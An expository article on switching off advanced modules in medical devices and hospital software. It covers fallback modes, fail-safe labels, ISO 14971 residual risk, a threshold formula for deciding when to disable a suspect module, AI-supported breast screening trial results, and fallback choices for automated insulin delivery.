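# Disabling advanced modules in medical AI: fallback states and the risk that remains

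## What is switched off, and what takes its place

Many medical devices and hospital programs contain an advanced module, a component that interprets patient data, predicts what will happen or decides what to do. It may be a neural network, a language model or a short piece of conventional control code. Simpler parts of the system measure, deliver treatment or enforce fixed limits. When the advanced module may be faulty, designers or users can disable it and rely instead on something simpler, such as a fixed dose or an older program, or on a nurse. This removes one source of harm but can create others, because the patient may depend on the lost function and the replacement may do the work less well. The outcome depends largely on which parts of the system keep running.

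### The layers of an infusion device

Blood pressure often falls during major surgery. Anesthesiologists raise it with norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, and normally adjust the infusion by hand. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* (Rinehart, Desebbe and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that adjusted the infusion automatically during abdominal operations on 12 patients. The system used no machine learning, but a learned controller would have the same role in it.

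At the bottom is the sensor: a catheter in an artery at the wrist, connected to a monitor that reports systolic pressure, the peak reached with each heartbeat. A laptop program compares each reading with a target of 130 mmHg and sets the infusion rate. This program is the advanced module. It is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which in its textbook form computes

u(t) = Kp · e(t) + Ki · ∫ e(t) dt + Kd · de(t)/dt

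where e(t) is the gap between target and measured pressure at time t, and the three constants determine how much weight goes to the present gap, the accumulated gap and the speed at which the gap is changing. A set of fixed rules then limits the infusion rate and how fast it can change. A pump delivers the drug. Above all this were the users: an anesthesia team that could halt the system, and an investigator who supervised it throughout. A second norepinephrine pump stood connected to the patient with its rate at zero, in case the system failed.

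Engineers call this a closed loop, because measurements of the patient automatically adjust the treatment. In an open loop, treatment follows a preset plan or a person's settings. The closed loop held pressure within 10% of the target for a median of 92.4% of the time. It changed the infusion rate almost five times a minute, more often than anyone would by hand over four hours. The backup pump never ran, so the trial gives no evidence about how patients fare with the module off.

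If only the PID controller stops, the system can no longer adjust the dose to the pressure automatically. The catheter and monitor still measure the pressure, the pump can still infuse at a fixed rate, and the anesthesiologist can still see the pressure and change the rate. The fixed limits may also be lost, because in this system they are part of the same laptop software as the controller, and a laptop crash would presumably remove both.

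The advanced module in Sarkar's *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) is a language model that proposes insulin doses but cannot command the pump directly. Fixed rules cap each dose according to how much insulin is still active in the body, and they block any insulin above the background (basal) rate when glucose is near the low range and falling fast. Another check looks for contradictions, such as a large dose alongside text stating that glucose is dropping. If it finds one, the system discards the proposal, returns to a preset basal rate and alerts a person. Sarkar tested the controllers only on simulated patients, so the work shows one way to arrange these parts but is not evidence that the arrangement protects real patients.

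Switching off the whole infusion device is a much larger step, because the drug stops and someone has to notice, start the backup pump and choose a rate. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond to low blood pressure, and that a changed norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to have an effect. On those figures, a shutdown could mean five minutes or more of low pressure. A pump that continued at a fixed rate would keep some drug flowing, although the rate would become wrong as the patient's needs changed.

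*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) describes two supervisory layers for heavy machinery. The lower layer disables a neural-network controller when performance drifts past set thresholds, and a model-based controller takes over. The higher layer shuts down the entire machine when disturbances are too large for the system to correct. Full shutdown is harder to justify in medicine because the patient's illness continues after the machine stops.

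### Fallback mode, safe state and residual risk

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a fallback mode as the mode or state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop medical devices. Here, "stops operating" means only that the device's normal automatic function stops. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug-delivery device with a disconnected sensor notifies the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level.

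Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025) note in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* that a fallback mode can also be manual control or no treatment at all. They describe the RNS System, an epilepsy implant that detects abnormal brain activity and responds with electrical stimulation. If electrosurgical equipment interferes with the implant, it suspends all therapy and detection until a clinician reprograms it.

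A fallback mode describes what the machine does. It is a safe state only if the remaining risk is acceptable for the patient and setting for as long as the mode lasts. Suspending an epilepsy implant might be acceptable if a clinic can reprogram it the same day. It is harder to accept if the patient must wait weeks, because Marks and colleagues report an 82% overall reduction in seizures with the device working. A fixed norepinephrine rate may be safe for ten minutes with an anesthesiologist at the bedside but dangerous overnight with nobody watching. In robotics too, no response is safe everywhere, and an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or bearing a load, according to the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

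Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures have taken effect, including any risk those measures create. When the infusion device's controller is off, this includes the chance that nobody hears the alarm, someone sets the backup pump wrongly, or hours of manual adjustment distract staff from the rest of the operation.

Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, so that the most important ones survive a fault. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes such a plan by Kim and colleagues for bedside devices that receive commands from a central supervisor over a network. In each round, the supervisor sends every device a list of modes instead of a single command. If a device misses the next message, it moves to the next mode on its list, and at the end of the list it enters a fail-safe mode.

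A norepinephrine system could similarly step down from automatic control using the arterial catheter to cautious automatic control using an arm cuff, then to a fixed rate with an alarm, and finally to manual control. Felippe and colleagues recommend explicit fallback modes and predefined triggers for manual takeover. They also warn about continuing to use the last pressure reading after the signal drops out. This may be acceptable for a very short gap, but over a longer one the controller keeps dosing based on an outdated reading.

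### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have used these three labels inconsistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some authors call a car system fail-operational if it keeps its full function after a fault, while others use the same word for a system that keeps only enough function to reach a defined stopping state. Their own taxonomy relies on four criteria, applied in order:

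1. whether a fault is present;
2. whether the system can maintain a safe state despite the fault;
3. whether it still provides its specified function;
4. whether its performance is at least nominal, meaning the level expected of a fault-free system.

They combine the second and third criteria in one quantity, o(f), where f is a particular combination of faults. The value of o(f) is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise. The fourth criterion compares the available performance, p_a(f), with the nominal performance, p_nom. A system with no fault is labelled operational. The other labels appear below, with hypothetical examples for an infusion device whose specified function is to regulate blood pressure automatically.

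| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) ≥ p_nom | A second controller takes over and holds pressure as tightly as the first |
| Fail-degraded | o(f) = 1 and p_a(f) < p_nom | The arterial signal fails, and automatic control continues less precisely on cuff readings |
| Fail-safe | o(f) = 0 | Automatic control stops, the pump holds a preset rate, and an anesthesiologist takes over |
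| Fail-unsafe | o(f) = −1 | The pump stops and nobody responds |

Each label applies to one combination of faults at one level of the system. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with electronic steering that uses two motors. On its own, a faulty motor that goes slack is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the required force, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely. Likewise, an infusion controller that shuts down cleanly may be fail-safe, while the patient's treatment, which includes the backup pump and the anesthesiologist, is fail-degraded. If nobody is there to take over, the same shutdown leaves the treatment fail-unsafe. A manufacturer could therefore accurately describe a controller as fail-safe and still tell a hospital little about what would happen to its patients. The label also depends on how the function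 is specified. If the function is "deliver norepinephrine" and not "regulate pressure automatically", a pump holding a preset rate counts as fail-degraded.

Stolte and colleagues expect the taxonomy to work outside the car industry, but they had not yet validated it in industrial development, and they question whether faults in real complex systems divide into a discrete list. The definitions also presume an adequate specification and full consideration of the technology's limitations, which is a problem for machine learning. A learned model can run as built and still misjudge a patient unlike those in its training data. Since no part has broken, there is no fault under the first criterion, and the system counts as operational while it does harm. Applying these labels to medical AI therefore requires treating a dangerously wrong output as a fault, whatever its cause.

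### Four ways to remove a module

In most of the examples so far, software inside the device detects a problem and automatically switches to a fallback mode that the designers chose in advance. Some devices also let a person make the switch. For example, a patient with the RNS implant can suspend therapy by holding a magnet near it, and therapy resumes when the magnet is moved away.

Suppose a hospital's managers turn off a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because its alerts have become unreliable. Nurses and doctors then have to work without the alerts, possibly with no plan for doing so, and no device enters a fallback mode in the FDA's sense. Staff who worked on the ward before the program was introduced may manage better than those who came later.

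Developers can also restrict a language model by disabling only some of its behavior. A health chatbot might stop suggesting doses but still explain what a drug is for. A person who asks about a dose then receives a refusal, a standard message or a referral. The effect on that person depends on where they go next, which the developer usually cannot see.

Finally, a supplier can retire a model, or a government can order its withdrawal. Every product that depends on the model may then lose a function at the same time, and hospitals don't choose when. Unlike a device with an internal switch, a distant supplier has no current patient readings when the change happens, and it can reduce the danger only through advance notice and a tested replacement.

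### Compared with what?

In each of these cases, the claim that a system is safer with its module off is incomplete without specifying what replaces the module. For norepinephrine, one alternative is manual adjustment, which randomized trials have compared directly with automatic control. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026) pooled such trials in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*. In five trials with 176 patients, automatic control increased the share of time that blood pressure was in the target range by about 34 percentage points and reduced the share of time that it was low by about 18 points.

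Replacing a working controller with manual adjustment would therefore probably worsen blood pressure control. The effect on patients' health is much less certain, because the pooled risk ratio for major adverse events was 0.73 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 3.44, a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm from automation. The trials also did not test an emergency switch to manual control. Their clinicians adjusted the drug by hand as the planned treatment, and taking over from a machine that has just failed could well be harder. A badly faulty controller might still be worse than either planned manual control or an emergency takeover.

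Removing a layer can also improve control. Felippe and colleagues describe two versions of an automatic system for obstetric anesthesia. The newer version added a layer that adjusted the drug injection speed based on the trend in blood pressure. Its median error was 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for the older version, probably because the added layer reacted to noise in the readings. With that layer disabled, the system would still have worked automatically, whereas the alternative in the norepinephrine trials was a person adjusting a pump by hand.

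## How disabling a module creates danger, and how to weigh it

The harm from a faulty module is usually easy to picture, such as a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis. Disabling the module can also cause harm, in at least six ways, some of which are hard to trace back to the decision to disable it. The medical examples below are invented.

### How removal causes harm

The simplest danger is that patients lose the benefit of the module. Suppose a program analyzes brain scans overnight and moves those with signs of bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. With the program off, the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, and a patient with a bleed waits two hours instead of ten minutes. Whoever later reviews the case may never connect the delay with the disabled program, since no equipment malfunctioned.

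Lower layers of the system may also keep acting after the module that restrained them is disabled. For example, a patient recovering from surgery presses a button for an opioid painkiller, and a pump delivers a dose unless the patient has reached an hourly limit. An advanced module blocks further doses if the patient's breathing slows, so the hospital has set a high limit. If staff disable only the module, the pump will still deliver doses up to that limit, and a relative who presses the button for a sleeping patient could stop the patient's breathing.

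Other components may still depend on a disabled module's output. For example, a hospital program might calculate antibiotic doses from a kidney-function estimate that an advanced module supplies. If someone turns off the module but its last estimate stays in the patient's record, the program could keep recommending full doses while the patient's kidneys fail over the next day. The FDA lists lost communication between components among the hazards of closed-loop devices. It also warns about separate control loops that act on the same patient, such as one that adjusts an anesthetic and another that supports blood pressure. Anesthetics can lower blood pressure, so if the pressure loop falls back to a fixed rate while the anesthetic loop keeps running, no automatic control will compensate when the anesthetic dose increases.

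Switching to the fallback can itself disturb treatment. Suppose a module has gradually raised a ventilator's pressure well above the usual starting value over several hours because the patient's lungs are stiff. If the module stops and the fallback begins from the usual value, parts of the lungs can collapse before anyone corrects the pressure. Starting the fallback from the current setting would avoid this drop, but if a fault had pushed that setting too high, the fallback would start too high. If a backup PID controller runs in the background, its accumulated-error term can grow while its commands have no effect, and its first real command may then be far too large. The FDA recommends designing devices so that switching between control algorithms does not adversely affect therapy.

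People may be unprepared to take over. For example, a nurse might be looking after several patients whose sedation adjusts automatically when one device switches to a fixed rate. The device shows this with a small symbol, which the nurse takes to mean that automatic control is still running, and the patient wakes and pulls out a breathing tube. The FDA calls this kind of misunderstanding mode confusion. It also warns that users who interact less with a patient and device may not know enough about either to intervene well, and long reliance on automation can erode the skills they need. Because designers cannot predict all such errors, the agency recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when a device enters a fallback mode.

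Finally, many units may fall back at once. For example, a faulty software update switches 40 infusion pumps to fixed rates. Each pump needs a nurse for ten minutes, and five nurses are free, so the last patient waits at least 70 minutes for a nurse. The manufacturer had judged the fallback safe by assuming that a nurse would arrive within five minutes, which was reasonable for one pump.

Some of this harm continues as long as the module is off, as with the delayed brain scans. Other harm, such as the sudden drop in ventilator pressure, comes from the switch itself and would be about the same whether the module stayed off for an hour or a week. A useful comparison needs a separate estimate for each.

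### What ISO 14971 requires

Manufacturers normally assess these dangers under ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices*. The International Organization for Standardization published the current third edition in 2019 and confirmed it on March 7, 2025. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

Van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, describes the standard's order of preference for controlling risk. Manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. An automatic switch to a simpler mode is a protective measure, while a line in the manual telling nurses to turn the module off is an instruction, which is the weakest kind of control.

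Five clauses bear most directly on a fallback:

| Clause | What the manufacturer must or may do | Application to the opioid pump |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3, residual risk evaluation | Estimate the risk that remains after a control measure and judge it against criteria set in advance | Estimate how often patients come to harm with the breathing module off |
| 7.4, benefit-risk analysis | If the risk is unacceptable and further control is impracticable, the manufacturer may examine whether the benefits outweigh it | Ask whether pain relief justifies the remaining danger |
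| 7.5, risks arising from risk control measures | Check whether a measure creates new risks or changes existing ones | Find out that the hourly limit is too generous without the module |
| 7.6, completeness of risk control | Check that the work covers every identified hazardous situation | Include the relative who presses the button |
| 8, overall residual risk | Weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the intended use | Consider breathing failure, untreated pain and the extra work for nurses together |

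Clause 7.5 matters most here because it requires manufacturers to estimate, evaluate and control any new or increased risk that comes from disabling a module. They cannot simply record "module disabled" as the solution to a fault. For the opioid pump, the designers might make the hourly limit drop automatically whenever the module is off. They would then have to consider patients whose pain the lower limit leaves untreated.

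To estimate such risks, van Vroonhoven explains, a manufacturer can split the probability of harm, P, into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. If the breathing module is off for one patient in 1,000, and one in 50 of those patients suffers breathing failure as a result, the probability of harm, P, is 1 in 50,000. The split is useful because different measures reduce each factor. More reliable software reduces P1, while a nurse who checks the patient every ten minutes reduces P2. Clause 8 guards against small risks that are each acceptable alone but add up to a large one.

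The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It also excludes decisions about using a device in a particular clinical procedure, which ISO notes may require a practitioner who knows the patient's health or opinion. A manufacturer can therefore comply fully and still leave an anesthesiologist to decide during an operation whether to turn off a suspect module.

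Showing that a fallback is acceptable does not show that it is better than leaving the module on. Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk of a device without a control measure that is always part of its design. This advice saves pointless work when the measure is an insulating cover, but somebody must decide when an automatic fallback should operate, and that decision requires estimates for the module both on and off. The definitions in ISO 14971 can also obscure the comparison. The standard defines harm as injury or damage and lists benefits separately, so a team that counts only injuries caused by the device might overlook the patient whose brain scan waited two hours.

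In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion to ISO 14971 for machine learning. Its final draft added no requirements to ISO 14971 but included an annex on devices with some autonomy. The published guidance excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Makers of those devices can still follow ISO 14971, but they have less guidance on applying it. The general companion guidance may also change, since DIN, the German standards body, lists a revision that began in July 2026.

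### A rule for when to disable

The comparison that ISO 14971 leaves open can be put into a formula. Suppose staff suspect a fault and must choose between leaving the module on and using the fallback until engineers have repaired it. The choice depends on six quantities:

- a is the rate of harm with the module on and healthy;
- b is the rate of harm with the module on and faulty;
- f is the rate of harm in the fallback mode;
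- s is the harm that each switch causes, including the later switch back;
- T is the number of hours until repair;
- q is the probability that the module is faulty, given what the staff know.

If they leave the module on, the expected harm over T hours is

T × [(1 − q) × a + q × b]

If they disable it, the expected harm is

s + T × f

Disabling is better when the second amount is smaller than the first. Dividing both by T and solving for q gives

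q > (f − a + s/T) / (b − a)

as long as a faulty module does more harm than a healthy one, so that b − a is positive. The top of the fraction is the hourly cost of disabling a module that turns out to be healthy. The bottom is the extra hourly harm that a fault causes.

Suppose, leaving aside harm from switching for now, that a healthy module leads to 1 harm per 10,000 patient-hours, a faulty one to 16 and the fallback mode to 4. These rates are invented. Disabling a healthy module then adds 3 harms, and a fault adds 15, so staff should disable the module once the probability of a fault exceeds 3/15, or 0.2. At that point the module is still four times as likely to be healthy as faulty, so staff following a good rule will often disable modules that were working properly.

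Now suppose that switching causes 6 harms per 10,000 switches and the repair takes two hours. That averages 3 harms per hour, which adds 3 to the top of the fraction and doubles the threshold to 0.4. As a check, at q = 0.4 either choice leads to 14 expected harms among 10,000 patients over the two hours. The table shows how the threshold changes with the fallback and the repair time, with a = 1 and b = 16.

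| Fallback rate f | Switching harm s | Hours until repair T | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | any | 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | any | 1.27 |

If the repair takes half an hour, switching gains nothing even if the fault is certain, because the disturbance causes exactly as much harm as the switch prevents. Over a day-long repair, the switch protects patients for much longer, so the disturbance hardly matters.

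The last row describes a patient who depends heavily on the module. The fallback causes 20 harms per 10,000 patient-hours, compared with 16 from the faulty module, so disabling the module would not help this patient even if it were certainly faulty. This could be true of someone whose heart barely beats without a pacemaker, if the fallback stopped the pacing. In such cases, the right response to a fault is to repair the module while it runs or to find a better fallback.

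The threshold can also fall below zero if the fallback does less harm than the module does when working properly, and switching itself does little harm. In that case, the module should be disabled whether or not it is faulty. The layer added to the obstetric anesthesia system that Felippe and colleagues describe may be an example, since the older version without it controlled blood pressure more closely.

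### What the rule leaves out

Good values for the formula are hard to find. The faulty rate b is especially uncertain because modules fail in different ways. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes gradual drift from sudden failure. Drift occurs when patients or medical practice change over time, or when a hospital uses a model on patients unlike those in the training data. A model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may underestimate the risk at a hospital where 20% do. Sudden failure can occur when a single abnormal input, such as an unreadable image, leads to a confident but wrong prediction.

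The two kinds of fault can call for opposite decisions. If drift raises the harm rate only from 1 to 3, while the fallback rate is 4, staff should leave the module on and retrain it. If a sudden failure would raise the rate to 61, they should disable the module once the probability of that failure exceeds 3/60, or 5%. When they cannot tell which fault it is and consider the two equally likely, they can use the average of the two faulty rates, 32, which gives a threshold of about 10%. Averaging works because expected harm rises linearly with the faulty rate, b. If the check is quick, it would be better to find out which fault it is.

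The probability q is also uncertain. Guan and colleagues note that a gradual decline in a model's performance may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. They cite a study of models that predicted in-hospital deaths using 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. Those models could remain effective for more than a year before gradual decline made retraining necessary. A hospital that tested such a model only at installation would have little basis for estimating q two years later.

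Even the fallback rate may change with circumstances. It was low for one infusion pump with a nurse nearby and much higher for 40 pumps at once. Applying a rule to each pump separately could lead to disabling all 40, and every one of those decisions could be wrong, because each calculation is based on the nurses being free.

Averages across patients cause a similar error. Suppose one patient in ten has a fallback rate of 20 and the rest have a rate of about 2.2, so that the average is 4. The average gives a threshold of 20%, which is wrong for both groups. Disabling the module would be right for most patients at a fault probability of 8%, but never right for the one in ten who depend on it. Staff should therefore set the threshold by patient group where the device allows it. The FDA notes more generally that safe mitigations differ between patient populations, places of use and clinical workflows.

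The formula also wrongly counts every harm equally, so ten minutes of mild low blood pressure counts as much as a death. Analysts can weight each harm by severity, which may change the result completely. If the harms in the fallback mode are on average five times as serious as those with the module on, a fallback rate of 4 has the effect of 20, and disabling the module never helps. People disagree about such weights, and device testing cannot settle how many hours of pain equal one episode of dangerously slow breathing.

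Perhaps the most useful correction is to look for a third option, such as having a nurse approve every dose the module proposes. Suppose this raises the harm rate with a healthy module from 1 to 1.5, because approvals cause delay, but lowers the rate with a faulty module from 16 to 5. If we ignore harm from switching, approval is the best choice when the probability of a fault is between about 4% and 71%. The original threshold of 20% falls inside that range, so it no longer matters. The advantage depends on the nurse having time to check the doses and catching the bad ones.

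Staff can also keep the part of a module that still works. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. A hospital might still use the ranking to decide whom to examine first, but disable any automatic action that depends on the exact probability.

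### Breast screening with and without AI

A large Swedish trial provides real figures for part of this comparison. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two ways of reading breast X-rays. In standard screening, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a commercial AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more, and the radiologists were supposed to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves.

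The AI-supported group did at least as well on every main measure.

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The figures for cancers found and for readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial.

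Based on these rates, a screening program that turned off the AI and returned to standard reading would find about 14 fewer cancers at screening for every 10,000 women. It is less clear how much harm this would do. The same women would have only about two more interval cancers, and the result is also compatible with no difference. The ratio of interval cancer rates, AI-supported to standard screening, was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and they did.

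The sensitivity figures need similar care. They are calculated by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers, or 338 out of about 420 with AI and 262 out of about 355 without. Random assignment should have made the underlying number of cancers similar in the two groups, so most of the 65 or so additional cancers in the AI group are probably ones that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that would never have caused illness. Earlier detection may save lives, but unnecessary treatment does harm. Hernström and colleagues found the types of cancer somewhat encouraging, because the additional invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more low-grade early cancers of the milk ducts than the other group.

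The workload is easier to calculate. AI-supported reading reduced the number of screen readings by 44.2% (61,248, versus 109,692 with standard reading). A program that returned to standard reading would therefore need about 80% more readings than it does with AI.

At the trial's rates, a clinic that screens 1,000 women a week and has only enough radiologists for AI-supported reading would do about 1,155 readings a week. If the AI failed and the clinic read every examination twice, the same staff could handle only about 560 women a week. The other 440 or so would join a backlog, which would grow to almost 1,800 after a month. The clinic could avoid most of the backlog by having one radiologist read each examination without AI, but the trial didn't include that method, and it would presumably miss more cancers than double reading.

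Whether radiologists could absorb the extra work depends on how much of their time screening takes. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* reports that in Norway, reading screening examinations took 9% of the working days available at breast centers in 2024. If AI cut that work by 44%, returning to the old method would take about another 4% of radiologists' time, which seems manageable for a few weeks. But the share ranged from 5% at one center to 21% at another, where the same change would take about 9% of their time. A center that had cut staff after adopting AI would have more trouble.

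Counting readings can also misstate the workload. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration* describes a different arrangement, in which AI replaced the second of two readers. Human readings fell by 50%, but cases that needed arbitration rose by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the time saved was 40%. The Swedish figures probably need less correction, because consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups (3.8% and 3.7% of women).

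The Swedish trial contains a small example of a working fallback. Software failures kept the AI system from analyzing 342 examinations in its group, and Hernström and colleagues report that the women affected received standard care. Conditions were favorable because the failures affected fewer than 1% of the group and the same 16 radiologists were already reading examinations by the standard method for the other half of the trial. A program that had used AI for ten years might have neither the spare staff nor recent practice with the standard method.

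The trial provides estimates of a and f, the detection rates with a healthy module and in the fallback mode. It provides no estimate of b, the rate with a faulty module, because nobody deliberately ran a faulty AI system on patients. For illustration, suppose a fault reduced detection from 6.4 to 3.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Leaving the faulty system on would miss 3.4 cancers that a healthy one would find, while standard reading would miss 1.4. If each missed cancer counts equally and switching does no harm, the program should return to standard reading once the probability of the fault exceeds 1.4/3.4, or about 41%. If the fault reduced detection only to 5.5, standard reading would find fewer cancers than the faulty system, so switching would not help.

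The 41% figure holds only if enough radiologists are available. If the switch would leave hundreds of women a week waiting, the harm from delay should be included in f, which raises the threshold. A program might do better to disable only the AI's triage, have two radiologists read as many examinations as staffing allows, and keep the marks on suspicious areas if tests show that they are still reliable.

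## Choosing the fallback state: the case of automated insulin delivery

How much harm a fallback does depends first on which one the designers choose. They have six broad options, which they can also combine.

| Option | Defensible when |
|---|---|
| Stop treatment | The patient can go without it for as long as the stop may last |
| Hold the last setting | That setting was sound and the patient's needs change slowly |
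| Follow a preset plan | The plan is up to date and the patient's needs are fairly predictable |
| Use a simpler algorithm | Its inputs are still reliable and it does not share the fault |
| Keep some functions | Those functions are safe without the disabled one |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is present, informed and able to act in time |

In automated insulin delivery, the right fallback state can change within hours. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must inject it or wear a pump. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose and the pump delivers it. The pump gives a slow background flow (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses) for meals or high glucose. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024)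 reports that users of current commercial systems still have to announce their meals. Most of the systems it reviews use conventional control software, but it describes one, Diabeloop's DBLG1, as based on machine learning.

### Too much insulin and too little

A pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, so only the body's own clearance can reduce an excess, as Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Glycemic Safety Tube*. Clearance is slow because the pump delivers insulin under the skin, and it has to seep into the blood from there. *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use* gives a half-life of about 45 minutes under the skin and only 5 minutes in the blood. If 2 units remain under the skin when the pump stops, 1 unit is left there after 45 minutes and an eighth of a unit after three hours. The effect on glucose lags further behind. Pinnaro and Tansey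 (2021), in *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes*, report that rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 15 to 20 minutes and peaks after one to two hours.

Stopping the pump therefore protects against low glucose, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death, but only after a delay. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) describes two adults who had severe low glucose during a trial. In both cases the algorithm had predicted the low and suspended insulin. The wireless link to the pump then failed, and the severe episode came an hour later. One patient had been more active than usual that day, and the other had probably received extra insulin by mistake while changing the pump's tubing. Both recovered. A working algorithm might not have helped them, since it had already stopped the insulin.

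If insulin delivery stops for a long time, glucose builds up in the blood and the body burns fat instead, which releases acids called ketones. In large amounts, ketones cause ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. The British hospital guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* warns that pump users are at particular risk because they do not usually take long-acting insulin.

*Time to Moderate and Severe Hyperglycemia and Ketonemia* (Klonoff, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) estimates how long these conditions take to develop after an insulin pump is suspended. It combines eight clinical studies in which researchers suspended people's pumps, and also simulates a suspension in 100 virtual adults.

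| Level reached | Clinical studies, mean | Simulation, fast / middle / slow |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose 16.7 mmol/L (300 mg/dL) | 5.8 hours | 4.75 / 6.75 / 9.25 hours |
| Glucose 22.2 mmol/L (400 mg/dL) | 8.5 hours | 5.75 / 8.75 / 12 hours |
| Ketones 1.6 mmol/L (moderate) | 8.0 hours | not simulated |
| Ketones 3.0 mmol/L (severe) | 14.2 hours | not simulated |

The fast and slow figures are for the virtual adults at the 95th and 5th percentiles of glucose rise. In the clinical studies, glucose rose by an average of about 2.1 mmol/L an hour. An earlier experiment with 19 people, *Quantifying the impact of a short-interval interruption of insulin-pump infusion sets* (2008), found a somewhat faster rise of about 1.7 mmol/L after a stop of only 30 minutes.

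Clinical advice is much stricter than these averages. *Diabetes and technology*, December 2025 guidance for general physicians, recommends giving replacement insulin within an hour of stopping a pump. This margin is sensible because the replacement needs time to work, and a blocked pump may have delivered too little insulin for hours before anyone noticed. Children may also have less time. *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls* warns that glucose can rise sharply and ketones develop within four to six hours.

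Low glucose can become an emergency within an hour, while high glucose usually takes most of a night to become one. Giving no insulin may therefore be the safest fallback for the first half hour but the most dangerous by morning.

### The options applied to insulin

Stopping insulin delivery is defensible when glucose is low or falling and something will restart the pump. Many pumps suspend basal insulin at a low reading, and Pinnaro and Tansey note that the suspension typically ends after a fixed maximum time if nobody acts. At least one learned insulin controller has zero insulin as its baseline, which is safe only with a similar time limit.

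Holding the last setting is risky because an automated system changes its rate constantly and may fail when the rate is at an extreme. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (Reenberg, Ritschel and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that can double the normal basal rate. Suppose the normal rate is 1 unit an hour and the system fails after a large dinner, when the rate is 2. Holding that rate for an eight-hour night would deliver 8 extra units. At the paper's assumed sensitivity of 2 mmol/L per unit, this is enough to lower glucose by 16 mmol/L. If the last rate was zero, holding it would lead toward ketoacidosis instead. The last setting is therefore suitable only for bridging a few missed readings.

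A preset basal program avoids both extremes. Pumps usually store one for manual use, with rates that vary by time of day. The program cannot respond to exercise or illness, and it can go out of date unnoticed while the automatic mode runs. The 780G pump now displays a warning if its manual program would deliver more insulin than the user typically needs, and MiniMed, the pump's brand, suggests that users who see the warning talk to their clinician.

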